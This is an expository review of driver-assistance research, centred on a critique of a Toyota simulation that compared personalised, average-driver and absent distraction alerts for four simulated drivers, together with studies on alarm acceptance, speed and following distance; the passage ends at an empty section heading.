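A strict alarm can prevent fewer crashes than a gentler one if too many drivers, or the most crash-prone ones, switch it off. Suppose the strict alarm prevents 40% of the relevant crashes among drivers who keep it on, and the gentler one, which everybody keeps on, prevents 30%. If a third of drivers switch the strict alarm off, it prevents only about 27% of the relevant crashes overall, less than the gentler one's 30%. If a fifth switch it off, it prevents 32%, more than the gentler one. But the drivers who switch it off may not be typical. If that fifth would have had a third of the crashes, the strict alarm again prevents only about 27%.

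The argument for a gentler system is strongest when the drivers who need help most are the ones who reject the strict version, but it also assumes that they would accept the gentle one and act on it. The British trials give little reason to expect this. Drivers could override ISA whenever they liked, yet those who intended to speed still found it less useful and less satisfying than other drivers did.

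Policymakers face the same choice on a larger scale. *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation* (Katteler, 2005) reports a Dutch trial in which 120 people drove for six weeks with a system that stopped them exceeding the speed limit. Katteler notes that such a system may improve safety more than a permissive one, but risks losing drivers' support because it restrains them. *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (Essential Evidence 4 Scotland, 2024) summarises a study of British stakeholders, most of whom wanted the public to accept the technology before it became standard. Half of those who favoured a system that intervenes thought an advisory one could come first, to build trust.

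People's preferences for themselves may also differ from the rules they would accept for everyone. After the British trials, 54% of participants were willing to have ISA in their own car if its use was voluntary, but 62% approved of requiring it in all new cars. One possible reason is that drivers who keep to the limit face less pressure from behind if other cars have to keep to it too.

Designers can also increase use of a system, without making people like it more, by changing what happens when drivers do nothing. Jamson's drivers had to accept each new limit and kept the system on for roughly half to 60% of the time. In the later trials, ISA switched itself back on after every override, and drivers drove without it for only 9% of the distance. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Jamson's drivers spent much of their time below the limit with the system off. European distraction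 warnings also switch themselves back on.

Automatic return doesn't help when a warning stays on and the driver ignores it. The designer then has to know whether a different message would work or whether the car has to intervene. Trials with real people rarely separate a driver's need for help from their receptiveness to it, because each person comes with both, and researchers can't ethically let someone crash to find out. With simulated drivers, researchers can set need and receptiveness independently.

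## Personal, average and no assistance compared on four simulated drivers

DeCastro and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute compared assistants on four simulated drivers who differed in how often they got distracted and how well alerts worked on them. Each drove with an assistant fitted to that driver, with one fitted to the average of the four, and with none. *HMIway-env*, by Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues, describes the simulator and an earlier trial of it with two drivers.

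### The merge task

HMIway-env extends highway-env, a simple traffic simulator that shows vehicles as moving rectangles. In highway-env's standard merge task, a car on a main highway nears a junction where other vehicles join from a ramp, and has to keep its speed up while making room for them. DeCastro and colleagues used three lanes and up to 20 other vehicles in random positions. The simulated driver chooses five times a second whether to speed up, slow down, hold speed, move left or move right.

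At each of these steps, the assistant either sounds an alert or stays quiet. It never operates the controls, so it can help only by changing the driver's attention.

The driver and the assistant are both programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more points. DeCastro and colleagues trained the driver first and then trained the assistant on that driver. The software observes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, much as a car's own sensors would measure them. The assistant therefore seems to work without a camera on the driver's face, and a personal assistant has the advantage that it practised on a driver with the same habits as the one it assists.

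### Lisa, Marge, Bart and Homer

Lisa is a confident, usually attentive driver who mostly ignores alerts. Marge is cautious, usually attentive and very receptive. Bart is confident, often distracted and mostly ignores alerts, and Homer is cautious, often distracted and very receptive. Together they cover every combination of high or low need and high or low receptiveness.

Four numbers define each driver. At every step, an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability $\beta$, and a distracted driver recovers with probability $\alpha$. The third number, $\eta$, measures receptiveness. The fourth, the obstacle inflation factor, makes other vehicles look larger to the driver than they are, so a cautious driver leaves more room. The average driver's values are the means of the four drivers' values. The last two columns follow from the equations below.

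| Driver | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | $\eta$ | Inflation | Time distracted, no alerts | Time distracted, alert always in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 3 | 20% | 19% |
| Marge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 9 | 20% | 0% |
| Bart | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 3 | 80% | 79% |
| Homer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9 | 80% | 0% |
| Average driver | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 6 | 50% | 0% |

### How an alert changes distraction

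The model has two states, attentive and distracted. Let $i_t$ be 1 while an alert is in effect and 0 otherwise. The chances of moving between the states are

$$P(\text{attentive} \to \text{distracted}) = \max(0,\ \beta - \eta\, i_t)$$

$$P(\text{distracted} \to \text{attentive}) = \min(1,\ \alpha + \eta\, i_t)$$

Every alert sets $i_t$ to 1 for a fixed number of steps, whoever is driving, and another alert in that time restarts the count. Gopinath and colleagues describe this as the driver accepting the alert, but under their equations no driver can refuse one. Bart accepts every alert and then behaves almost exactly as before, because his $\eta$ is 0.01.

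In the long run, the driver is distracted for a share $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the time, which gives the percentages in the table. During an alert, Bart's chance of becoming distracted falls from 0.80 to 0.79 and his chance of recovering rises from 0.20 to 0.21. Marge and Homer can't become distracted during an alert, because it subtracts 1 from their probability of becoming distracted and the result is cut off at zero.

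A distracted driver repeats the last action that the car carried out:

$$v_t = \begin{cases} v_{t-1} & \text{if distracted} \\ a_t & \text{if attentive} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_t$ is the action the car carries out and $a_t$ is the driver's own choice. If Homer loses attention just after deciding to speed up, he keeps speeding up until he regains it.

For every driver in the table, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1, so the chance of being distracted at the next step doesn't depend on whether the driver is distracted now. Bart's attention is like a weighted coin tossed five times a second. His spells of distraction last one second on average, and about one in nine lasts longer than two seconds. Lisa's last a quarter of a second on average. A person reading a message looks away for longer than that, so the model is closer to a rapid, intermittent loss of control than to the glances that gaze cameras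 measure.

### What the assistant earned points for

DeCastro and colleagues print the full list of rewards. The points apply at each step.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Speed | 5 × current speed ÷ maximum speed |
| Crash | −5 |
| Driving in the right-hand lane | +0.1 |
| Driving below target speed in the merging lane | −0.1 × shortfall as a share of target speed |
| Changing lanes | −0.1 |
| Driver distracted | −10 |
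| No alert, and the driver was attentive one step earlier | +10 |
| Alert, and the driver goes from distracted to attentive | +30 |

The last two rows are there to make the assistant save its alerts for drivers who need them, but they also reward catching lapses more than preventing them. If a driver never loses attention, the assistant earns 10 points a step by staying quiet. If the driver alternates between attentive and distracted, it averages 15. When attention lapses, the assistant gets 10 points for silence and loses 10 for the distraction. At the next step, it sounds an alert, the driver recovers and it earns 30.

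The assistant also gets the 30 points when the driver would have recovered anyway. Bart recovers at 20% of his distracted steps without help and at 21% with an alert in effect. Alerting him whenever he is distracted would therefore earn many points while hardly changing his behaviour. It would also lose no points, because the assistant gives up the points for silence only when it alerts an attentive driver.

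### The survey of 500 people

Gopinath and colleagues recruited 500 people with US driving licences and showed them eight clips of simulated driving, which combined a low or high inflation factor with four levels of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.6. Participants rated how distracted and risky the driver seemed, how safe they would feel as a passenger and how closely the driving resembled their own. None of them drove, heard an alert or used an assistant, so the survey tests only whether the simulated driving looks as the researchers intended.

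The table gives average ratings on two of the four-point scales. Higher numbers mean more distracted or less safe.

| $\beta$ | Distracted, less cautious driver | Distracted, more cautious driver | Unsafe, less cautious driver | Unsafe, more cautious driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.07 | 1.67 | 2.69 | 2.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 3.23 | 1.91 | 3.40 |
| 0.4 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.49 | 2.24 |
| 0.6 | 3.37 | 3.14 | 3.82 | 3.54 |

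Both drivers looked more distracted and less safe at a setting of 0.6 than at 0, but the ratings didn't change steadily in between. The less cautious driver seemed less distracted at 0.2 than at 0. The more cautious driver got nearly the worst safety rating at 0.2 and the best at 0.4. Gopinath and colleagues attribute the poor ratings at 0.2 to a lane change that looked dangerous. With only one clip for each combination, a single manoeuvre can affect the ratings more than the setting does. The clips also stopped at 0.6, so they included no driver as distracted as Bart or Homer.

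DeCastro and colleagues describe the findings as broadly consistent with what people expect of distracted and cautious driving, which is fair for the extremes.

### Results for each driver

The first table shows the average distraction penalty per run. Each distracted step subtracts 10 points, so a score of −80 means eight distracted steps, or 1.6 seconds.

| Assistant | Lisa | Marge | Bart | Homer | Mean |
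|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | −85 | −80 | −123 | −117 | −101 |
| Average-driver | −181 | −45 | −744 | −162 | −283 |
| None | −192 | −176 | −745 | −770 | −471 |

The second shows the high-speed return, the sum of the points for speed over a run. Higher numbers mean more progress along the road.

| Assistant | Lisa | Marge | Bart | Homer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 445 | 446 | 444 | 458 | 448 |
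| Average-driver | 447 | 421 | 432 | 391 | 423 |
| None | 451 | 423 | 428 | 404 | 427 |

The personal assistants have the best mean results in both tables. The average-driver assistant cuts distraction by 40% compared with no help and leaves speed about the same. Results differed greatly between drivers.

Marge's distraction penalty was smaller with the average-driver assistant than with her own (−45 against −80), but her high-speed return was 25 points lower. The average-driver assistant barely helped Bart, who scored −744 with it and −745 with no help. It reduced Homer's penalty from −770 to −162, while his high-speed return dropped slightly, from 404 to 391. Homer's own assistant did better than the average one on both measures, so only Marge faced a trade-off between distraction and speed.

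DeCastro and colleagues attribute Marge's result to the average assistant's training on a driver who gets distracted more often than she does. That assistant presumably sounds more alerts than she needs, and each one keeps her attentive for a while. The rewards may also contribute. Marge is attentive 80% of the time without help, so an assistant trained on her gets the most reward by staying quiet except during her occasional lapses. Her personal assistant may therefore have received more total reward than the average one, but the tables don't include that figure.

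The average driver's receptiveness is 0.505, halfway between 0.01 and 1.0, yet this is enough for an alert to have its full effect. An alert cuts that driver's chance of becoming distracted from 0.5 to zero and raises the chance of recovering from 0.5 to 1, so the average driver responds as completely as Marge and Homer do. As with Ana, Ben and Carla, the average matches none of the drivers, and here it doesn't show that two of them ignore alerts.

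Homer's speed is harder to explain. Alerts affect the car only through his attention, and he was distracted for about 12 steps with his own assistant and 16 with the average one. Yet his high-speed return differed by 67 points. The timing of the alerts may explain this. Since a distracted driver repeats the last action, an assistant personalised to Homer could leave him alone while he is speeding up and alert him when he is slowing down. Gopinath and colleagues saw something like this in their trial. With a driver who ignored alerts, the assistant sounded few while the car was going fast, even though the driver was distracted, and more once the car slowed.

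Neither table has a margin of error, and DeCastro and colleagues don't say how many runs each average covers. Based on the equations, Marge's penalty without help would typically vary by about 38 points between runs by chance. The 35-point difference between her two assistants would therefore be weak evidence if each average covered only a handful of runs, but could be reliable with hundreds.

### Bart's and Lisa's scores don't fit the equations

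These scores do not appear to match the printed parameters. A step earns at most 5 points for speed, so a high-speed return of 444 takes at least 88.8 steps. Bart's penalty of −123 with his personal assistant means 12.3 distracted steps, so he was distracted for less than 14% of the run. Under the equations, he would be distracted about 79% of the time even if an alert were always in effect.

| Driver and assistant | Distracted steps | Fewest possible steps in the run | Highest possible share distracted | Share by the equations |
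|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bart, personal | 12.3 | 88.8 | 14% | 79–80% |
| Bart, average-driver | 74.4 | 86.4 | 86% | 79–80% |
| Bart, none | 74.5 | 85.6 | 87% | 80% |
| Lisa, personal | 8.5 | 89.0 | 10% | 19–20% |
| Lisa, average-driver | 18.1 | 89.4 | 20% | 19–20% |
| Lisa, none | 19.2 | 90.2 | 21% | 20% |

The scores with the average-driver assistant and with no help fit the model's equations well. Without help, the four drivers' penalties match what the equations would produce in runs of about 88 to 96 steps, or 18 to 19 seconds. Bart's and Lisa's scores with their personal assistants are far too good to fit the equations. Better driving can't explain them, because in the equations only an alert changes the chance of distraction.

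A misprint in Bart's receptiveness would not account for the gap. To be distracted only 14% of the time, he would need an $\eta$ of at least 0.66 instead of 0.01. But a driver that receptive would also have responded to the average-driver assistant, and Bart didn't. The personal assistants may have run with different settings from the ones in print, or the scores may come from a different calculation. DeCastro and colleagues do not explain the gap.

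The gap affects the main result. Across the four drivers, the personal assistants beat the average-driver assistant on distraction by a total of 727 points, 717 of them from Bart and Lisa. If those two drivers' personal scores are replaced with the best the equations allow, about −702 for Bart and −169 for Lisa, the personal mean falls from −101 to −267, compared with −283 for the average-driver assistant.

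For Marge and Homer, whose scores do fit the equations, the combined distraction penalty was nearly the same with personal assistants (−197) as with the average one (−207). The case for personalised design then depends on their high-speed returns, which were 25 and 67 points higher with their own assistants.

The average-driver assistant failed Bart almost completely, but by the printed equations, so would any assistant that can only sound alerts. A personal design could help him only by doing something else, such as braking, and the simulation includes only alerts.

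### High-speed return and crashes

High-speed return sounds like a measure of speed, but it is closer to a measure of distance. Each step lasts a fifth of a second, so the points for speed add up to

$$\sum_t 5\,\frac{\text{speed}_t}{\text{maximum speed}} = \frac{25 \times \text{distance travelled}}{\text{maximum speed}}$$

with distance in metres and speed in metres per second. If the maximum speed was 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, each point is worth 1.2 metres. The average-driver assistant then cost Marge about 30 metres over a run of less than 20 seconds, and Homer about 80, compared with their own assistants.

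A shorter distance can mean that the car drove more slowly or that it crashed and stopped early. In highway-env's source code, a run of the merge task ends when the car crashes or passes the ramp. If the Toyota version kept that rule, every car that passed the ramp would have covered about the same distance and scored about the same, however slowly it drove, so a low average would suggest crashes. If the runs lasted a fixed time, a low average could mean slow driving, crashes or both. DeCastro and colleagues don't state when a run ends or report a crash rate for any driver, so Homer's 391 could come from a careful driver or one who sometimes crashed.

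Research on automated driving often omits details of this kind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) closely examined ten publications in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, and only one fully described its rewards, the weight it gave to later rewards, the length of a step and the conditions for ending a run.

They also propose a test for reward functions: a car that stays parked should score higher than one that crashes halfway through its trip, since anybody would prefer the first. Of the nine published reward functions they could score, seven gave the crash a higher score. Toyota's driving rewards would too, because a car that drives at full speed and crashes halfway through a 90-step run earns about 225 points and loses 5 for the crash, while a parked car earns almost none.

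The penalty for a crash equals the points the car earns in a fifth of a second at full speed, compared with five seconds under highway-env's default weights. With so low a penalty, a good total score would be weak evidence of safety. The simulated drivers may still have crashed rarely, because a crash that ends the run also forfeits all later points for speed.

Long stretches of distraction can also make a full run score worse than an early crash. In highway-env's *Rewards*, the simulator's developers explain that they forbid negative rewards because software that expects to lose points may learn to crash early and end the run. Toyota's rewards include large negative ones. Without help, Bart loses 745 points for distraction and earns 428 for speed. Even with about 190 points for the assistant's silence, a full run scores lower than the −5 he would get for crashing at once. He evidently didn't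 learn to crash early, since earning 428 points for speed takes at least 86 steps.

### The receptive driver who followed closer

The only measure of danger in either paper comes from the companion trial, in which Gopinath and colleagues compared two drivers. Driver 2 was more cautious (inflation factor 9, receptiveness 1.0) than Driver 1 (inflation factor 3, receptiveness 0.1). Both became distracted with probability 0.4 per step and recovered with probability 0.6. The researchers varied the points the assistant earned for staying quiet, to make alerts rarer.

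| Measure | Driver 1, 3 points | Driver 2, 3 points | Driver 1, 6 points | Driver 2, 6 points | Driver 1, 9 points | Driver 2, 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed reward | 438 | 444 | 424 | 382 | 430 | 372 |
| Distraction penalty | −316 | −39 | −330 | −89 | −349 | −98 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.48 s | 0.19 s | 0.49 s | 0.22 s | 0.52 s | 0.26 s |
| Alerts accepted | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

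Unlike Bart's and Lisa's personal scores, these scores are consistent with the equations. If each distracted step lowered the score by 10 points here too, Driver 1 was distracted for at most 36% to 41% of the run, and the equations predict between 30% and 40%.

Driver 2, the more receptive driver, was far less distracted than Driver 1 at every setting but came closer to hitting the car ahead. At the middle setting, Driver 2's minimum time to collision was 0.22 seconds, compared with 0.49 for Driver 1. Both times are too short for a person to brake, since even drivers who expect a signal take about half a second to react. Driver 2 would seem much safer in a study that measured only distraction.

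Gopinath and colleagues suggest that a driver who responds to alerts can follow more closely. In this trial, a single policy controlled both the driving and the alerts, so the driver learned to drive with the assistant from the start. Nothing in the rewards discouraged a short gap. The developers of highway-env deliberately leave safe distance out of their rewards, expecting software to keep back because the car ahead might brake. An assistant that restores the driver's attention gives the driver less reason to keep back. Reinmueller and colleagues found that people also followed the car ahead more closely when they had an adaptive alarm.

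The explanation is uncertain, though, because Driver 2 was also more cautious and should have kept further back. The two drivers differ in both caution and receptiveness, so the trial can't separate the effects. Gopinath and colleagues also don't say whether they measured the gap to the real vehicle ahead or to the enlarged one the driver perceived. Measuring to the enlarged one would make a cautious driver seem closer than they were.

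### Shared and personal assistants in other simulations

A shared design sometimes beats a personal one in other simulations too. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) compares driving software trained on a single model of everybody's preferences with software trained on models that allow for differences between people. In a highway simulator, personalised models did better for a user who liked speed and for one who liked the right-hand lane. For a third, whose priority was avoiding collisions, the single model beat every personalised one. The researchers suspect that their data had too few varied examples of this behaviour, since the only signal was a penalty for each collision. On average across users, a personalised approach still did best.

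This is relevant to Marge, another cautious driver for whom the shared design did better on one measure. It also suggests that personalising is hardest for rare events such as crashes, because one driver provides few examples to learn from.

*Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring safety. It simulated a spoken assistant on a highway where vehicles merge without noticing the driver, who expects them to give way. The assistant can say "Slow down!" or something longer, and each word takes about 0.3 seconds. An assistant that ignored all delays succeeded in 28% of runs. Allowing for speaking time raised this to 87%, and allowing for the driver's reaction time as well raised it to 93%. Most of the gain came from allowing for speaking time, which is the same for every driver.

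Hsu and colleagues compared a shared assistant with a matched one only in another task, landing a spacecraft while avoiding hazards that the pilot can't see. The shared assistant was trained on pilots whose reaction delays averaged two steps, about 0.6 seconds, and the matched one on the exact delay of the pilot it was helping. For delays of two steps or fewer, the shared assistant succeeded in 96% to 98% of landings, about as often as the matched one. For a delay of three steps, the shared assistant never succeeded and the matched one succeeded in only 11% of landings. Like Bart, the slowest pilots got nothing from the shared design and would have gained little from a personal one.

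*AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2025) simulated a driver who followed lane-change advice half the time and otherwise made their own choices. One adviser learned how often the driver complied and accounted for this when giving advice, while another treated the refusals as random noise.

| | No advice | Ordinary adviser | Adviser that allows for refusals |
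|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 23.5 km/h | 29.6 km/h | 31.0 km/h |
| Travel time | 38.8 s | 35.1 s | 34.7 s |
| Penalty for getting too close to other vehicles | −151 | −199 | −179 |

Allowing for refusals made the advice better on all three measures, but the driver kept the safest distances with no advice. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra lane changes. As with high-speed return, an assistant can help a driver make progress but leave them closer to a collision. Sun and colleagues simulated only one level of compliance, so the result doesn't show how much an adviser fitted to each driver would gain over one fitted to a typical driver.

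### What the simulated drivers leave out

DeCastro and colleagues explicitly assume in the Toyota model that cautious drivers are receptive to assistance and confident ones are not. The British speed-limiter trials give this some support, since people who intended to speed overrode the system more. But a cautious driver can find alarms irritating, and a fast driver can welcome a warning. Neither kind is among the four simulated drivers, so the model can't show how an average-driver assistant would do for them. The means also weight the four drivers equally, as if a quarter of all drivers were like Bart.

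Each personal assistant was trained on its own driver, so the comparison assumes the driver's type is known in advance. A real car would have to infer it, and the same paper proposes a way to do so from recorded driving. The car would sometimes be wrong, but the paper gives no results for Bart driving with Lisa's assistant or Homer with Marge's. Without those figures, it is unclear how often a car would have to identify its driver correctly for personal assistants to beat the average one.

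The simulated drivers' receptiveness also never changes. An assistant could alert Bart at every distracted step, about four times a second, without making him less receptive, but a real driver could get annoyed and switch the alarm off.

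## What assistance does to speed and following distance

In the four-driver simulation, the average-driver assistant kept Marge more attentive than her personal one did, but left her with a lower high-speed return. Real drivers may not face the same trade-off, because assistance can raise or lower their speed. People often slow down when they do something distracting, which the simulated drivers couldn't do. If an assistant gets a real driver to pay attention again, the driver no longer has that reason to slow down and may speed up. However, a cautious driver who watches the road more may notice more to be careful about, and a driver who hears repeated alerts may slow down just to stop the alerts.

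Suppose a driver travels at 120 km/h when attentive and 112 km/h when distracted, and is distracted for 30% of the trip time. The average speed is 117.6 km/h. An assistant that cuts the distracted share to 10% raises the average to 119.2 km/h. If the alerts also make the driver slow down by 2 km/h throughout, the average is 117.2 km/h. Distraction falls by two thirds in both cases, so average speed alone can't show whether the assistant is working.

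### Why a bad alert costs more at speed

The table shows what happens if an alarm comes half a second late. The driver brakes at 5 metres per second squared and would have stopped just short of a stationary car if the alarm had come on time.

| Speed | Distance covered per second | Extra distance before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 6.9 m | 30 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 27.8 m | 13.9 m | 42 km/h |
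| 130 km/h | 36.1 m | 18.1 m | 48 km/h |

The energy of the impact grows in proportion to the original speed, so the same half-second error adds 2.6 times as much impact energy at 130 km/h as at 50. A needless alert is also riskier at higher speeds. If it draws the driver's eyes to the dashboard for a second, the car travels 14 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 36 metres at 130. An assistant that lets drivers go faster therefore has to time its alerts more accurately.

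### Drivers who slow down when distracted

Bassani, Catani and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver monitoring technologies improve the driving behaviour of distracted drivers?*, tested a distraction warning in a simulator at the Politecnico di Torino. Forty-two people drove on a motorway with a 130 km/h limit, in three groups of 14. One group only drove, another also did sums on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel, and the third did the sums while a camera tracked their eyes. If drivers in the third group looked down, the system beeped within two seconds, and after three seconds a recorded voice told them to look ahead. The researchers had asked this group to carry on with the sums despite the warnings.

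| Group | Speed, light traffic | Speed, denser traffic | Weaving, light traffic | Weaving, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not distracted | 123 km/h | 123 km/h | 22 cm | 22 cm |
| Distracted | 114 km/h | 115 km/h | 34 cm | 42 cm |
| Distracted, with warnings | 123 km/h | 128 km/h | 32 cm | 33 cm |

Warnings seem to have restored distracted drivers' speed but not their steering. Distracted drivers slowed down, but those who got warnings drove about as fast as attentive drivers. The warned drivers still weaved significantly more than attentive drivers, with weaving measured as the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane. They weaved less than unwarned distracted drivers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

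Average speed didn't differ significantly between the groups either, and it varied widely within each group. Bassani and colleagues did find that warned men drove significantly faster than distracted men without warnings, by about 22 km/h. Warned women drove about 24 km/h slower than warned men, but this difference fell just short of significance, and each group had only five women. Designing different warnings for men and women on that evidence would be unwise.

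Slowing down offsets some of the danger of distraction. Bassani and colleagues estimate average speeds of 122.1 km/h for attentive drivers and 113.6 km/h for distracted ones, after allowing for age, sex and experience. If attentive drivers react in 1.2 seconds, distraction adds the 0.9 seconds found in the SAVE-IT simulator, and both groups brake at 5 metres per second squared, an attentive driver needs 156 metres to stop. A distracted driver needs 186 metres at the same speed but 166 at the lower speed, so slowing down offsets about two thirds of the extra distance.

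The warned drivers averaged 124.0 km/h, and at that speed they would have to react within 1.37 seconds to stop in the same 166 metres. The warning would therefore have to remove about four fifths of the delay that distraction causes just to match the stopping distance of drivers who are left to slow down. It may not do so if it brings drivers' eyes back for a moment but leaves them thinking about the sums.

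The effect also depends on who is driving. Earlier research that Bassani and colleagues cite found that distraction slowed inexperienced drivers more than experienced ones. An assistant that restores attention could therefore increase novices' speed the most.

### Mental distraction and cruise control

Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed from moment to moment, so it could stop distracted drivers from slowing down. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested this with 29 people in a simulator in Liège. Each person drove the same route six times, at three levels of traffic and roadworks, with and without a voice asking them to add two-digit numbers. They could switch cruise control on and off as they liked.

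Distracting drivers with mental arithmetic did not significantly change how much they used the assistance. In light traffic, they had it on for 52% of the time without the arithmetic and 53% with it. Harder driving conditions reduced use more, to 43% and 42% respectively in heavy traffic with roadworks.

Drivers stayed within the speed limit more of the time when distracted. With cruise control on in light traffic, they were within it 48% of the time while doing sums and 39% otherwise. The change in speed was small, though, since the difference disappeared when Halin and colleagues allowed a 5% margin, or 4.5 km/h on the 90 km/h motorway. Without the margin, drivers kept to the limit much less with cruise control on than off, partly because the system drifted slightly above its set speed. With the margin, they kept to it slightly more with cruise control on.

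Drivers weaved less while doing sums, unlike the distracted drivers in Torino, whose task also required their eyes and a hand. A system that treats every kind of distraction alike may therefore intervene when the driver has good control of the car. In the Liège simulator, the brake pedal did nothing while cruise control was on, so drivers had to press a button before they could brake. This limits the comparison with real cars.

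### Advice that slows drivers down

Birrell and Young (2011), in *The impact of smart driving aids on driving performance and driver distraction*, tested two versions of a display that gave drivers advice as they drove. In a simulator, average speed fell in both simple and complex driving conditions, while distraction and workload did not increase. Torino's warnings, by contrast, accompanied higher speeds, but they were meant to interrupt another task rather than give advice about driving.

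The effect of wording is less certain. In *Information, assessment, or decision*, Picco, Stuiver and colleagues (2025) tested three displays that gave drivers feedback on speed and following distance. One showed the figures, another a thumbs up or down, and the third an instruction such as "slow down". Each person drove an 11 km simulated route once with each display and once with none, and the researchers analysed the driving of 27 people.

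| Measure | No feedback | Figures | Thumb | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 67.7 km/h | 67.9 km/h | 67.7 km/h | 66.8 km/h |
| Time above the speed limit | 22.1% | 26.1% | 24.3% | 20.1% |
| Time less than 2 s behind the car ahead | 19.7% | 23.2% | 17.7% | 15.9% |
| Acceptability of speed feedback, out of 100 | – | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.1 |

Drivers drove best with the instruction, but the improvement over no feedback was not statistically significant. The figures significantly increased the time spent above the speed limit, perhaps because drivers used them to hold a speed just over it. Yet for speed, drivers liked the figures best and the instruction least. A car that personalised its display by asking drivers what they wanted would have given many of them the one associated with the most speeding.

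Picco and colleagues suggest that drivers may have enough information but lack a motive to change. If so, personalising the message won't help much unless it also changes what drivers want.

*BlurDriving* (Li, Colley and colleagues, 2026) used drivers' ratings and behaviour to personalise how strongly a virtual-reality display blurred things such as buildings and advertisements, aiming to reduce mental load before drivers became distracted. The blur did not significantly improve driving performance, mental load or feelings of safety among 23 people in normal traffic or 24 in a harder test, part of which included a distracting memory task. Some drivers said it helped them focus, while others found it tiring or felt less sure of what was ahead.

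### Drivers who use up the safety margin

Drivers can also offset the safety gained from assistance by driving faster or following more closely. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* uses anti-lock brakes as an example of this behavioural adaptation. In early trials, test drivers braked from a set speed and stopped in a shorter distance on wet surfaces. Because the speed was fixed, the trials couldn't show how fast people would choose to drive once they had the brakes.

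Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998), in *Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, sorted simulator participants into four groups by how fast they said they drove and how well they said they ignored distractions. With ACC, participants drove faster, came closer to the car ahead and braked harder, and their group made little difference.

*Driving with intelligent vehicles* (Hoedemaeker, 2000), a later overview, reports that the slow drivers' minimum headway shrank much more than the fast drivers' did, and that their braking force in an emergency stop increased much more. The system changed all drivers in the same direction, but it changed the slow ones most. This makes a stored profile less reliable, because a car that learned a cautious driver's habits without cruise control might wrongly assume that the driver still kept a long gap when using it. Only the fast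 drivers disliked versions that they could not override.

Sensation seekers may be more at risk with adaptive cruise control. On a test track, eighteen experienced drivers followed another car with and without the system while doing a side task. With it on, they found more items per minute in the side task but responded more slowly to hazards, and the effect was strongest among high sensation seekers. High sensation seekers also preferred the later, personal alarm in the Leeds experiment, but using that alarm with cruise control on would give the slowest responders less time to react.

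There is no settled explanation of why drivers speed up. *What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018) compared three theories, which hold that drivers adjust their speed to keep the risk they feel, the difficulty of the task or their margin for error constant. Twenty-four people drove faster in wider lanes, as expected, but none of the three measures explained the change convincingly. How often drivers reversed the steering explained it better. A designer can still prevent the speeding without knowing its cause. Melman and colleagues had earlier found that steering help didn't make people drive faster if it switched off above a set speed. That rule needs no information about the driver, since anyone who exceeds that speed loses the help.

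A shared setting may also work for following distance. The US Federal Highway Administration tested adaptive cruise control in cars that exchange data by radio, using scenarios that included a vehicle merging ahead and an emergency. Drivers' preferred gap did not significantly affect whether they avoided a collision, although those following more closely tended to step in sooner. The agency concluded that the system's gap setting mattered more than personal preference.

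Hoedemaeker found that drivers most liked a system that let them switch between short and long gaps. But many chose gaps longer than 1.2 seconds, which eliminated the expected increase in motorway capacity. A fixed gap of 1.2 seconds or less would preserve that increase. The longer gaps were probably safer, though, since 1.2 seconds leaves a distracted driver little time to react.

### Help that follows the driver's aim

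Racing simulators can show whether assistance makes drivers faster without causing more collisions. In *Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024), the Toyota Research Institute built an assistant that adds steering, throttle and braking to the driver's. It infers whether the driver wants to overtake the car ahead or stay behind it, and helps accordingly. The researchers trained it on simulated drivers of varying skill and compared it with an assistant that didn't infer what the driver wanted to do.

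On a winding 960-metre section, the assistant that inferred the driver's aim increased progress by about 72 for drivers trying to pass and 61 for those staying behind, apparently in metres. The other assistant reduced progress by 11 and 21. Average collisions fell by 0.2 for the passing drivers but rose by 0.1 for those staying behind. Each result averages only five drivers, who differed widely, so the effect on collisions is uncertain. Each simulated driver kept the same aim throughout, but an aim can change within a minute, so inferring it is closer to state-adaptive than to personalised design.

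Work with real people suggests that help that gradually decreases can make drivers faster and better at staying on the track. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 48 people practised on a simulated racetrack with no steering help, full help, or help that decreased according to each person's scores. When everyone later drove without help, the group whose help had decreased averaged 108.8 seconds a lap, compared with 112.2 for those who had practised without help and 111.9 for those who had always had full help. That group also strayed outside the track limits least.

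The computer controlled the throttle and brakes, so the faster laps came from better steering rather than a decision to take more risk. The experiment is weaker evidence for fitting help to the individual, because Shen and colleagues didn't test a fading schedule that was the same for everyone. The personal schedules also stayed close to a common curve, and all of them reduced assistance to zero by the last two practice runs.

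Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, tested assistance software with 60 people learning to race or park in a simulator. The software steered learners towards situations where help made the most difference, then reduced the help there. Learners who used it had half as many collisions as people practising alone, and their unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much as with ordinary blended control. In everyday driving, unassisted skill matters most when the assistance fails.

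### When a lower speed is safer

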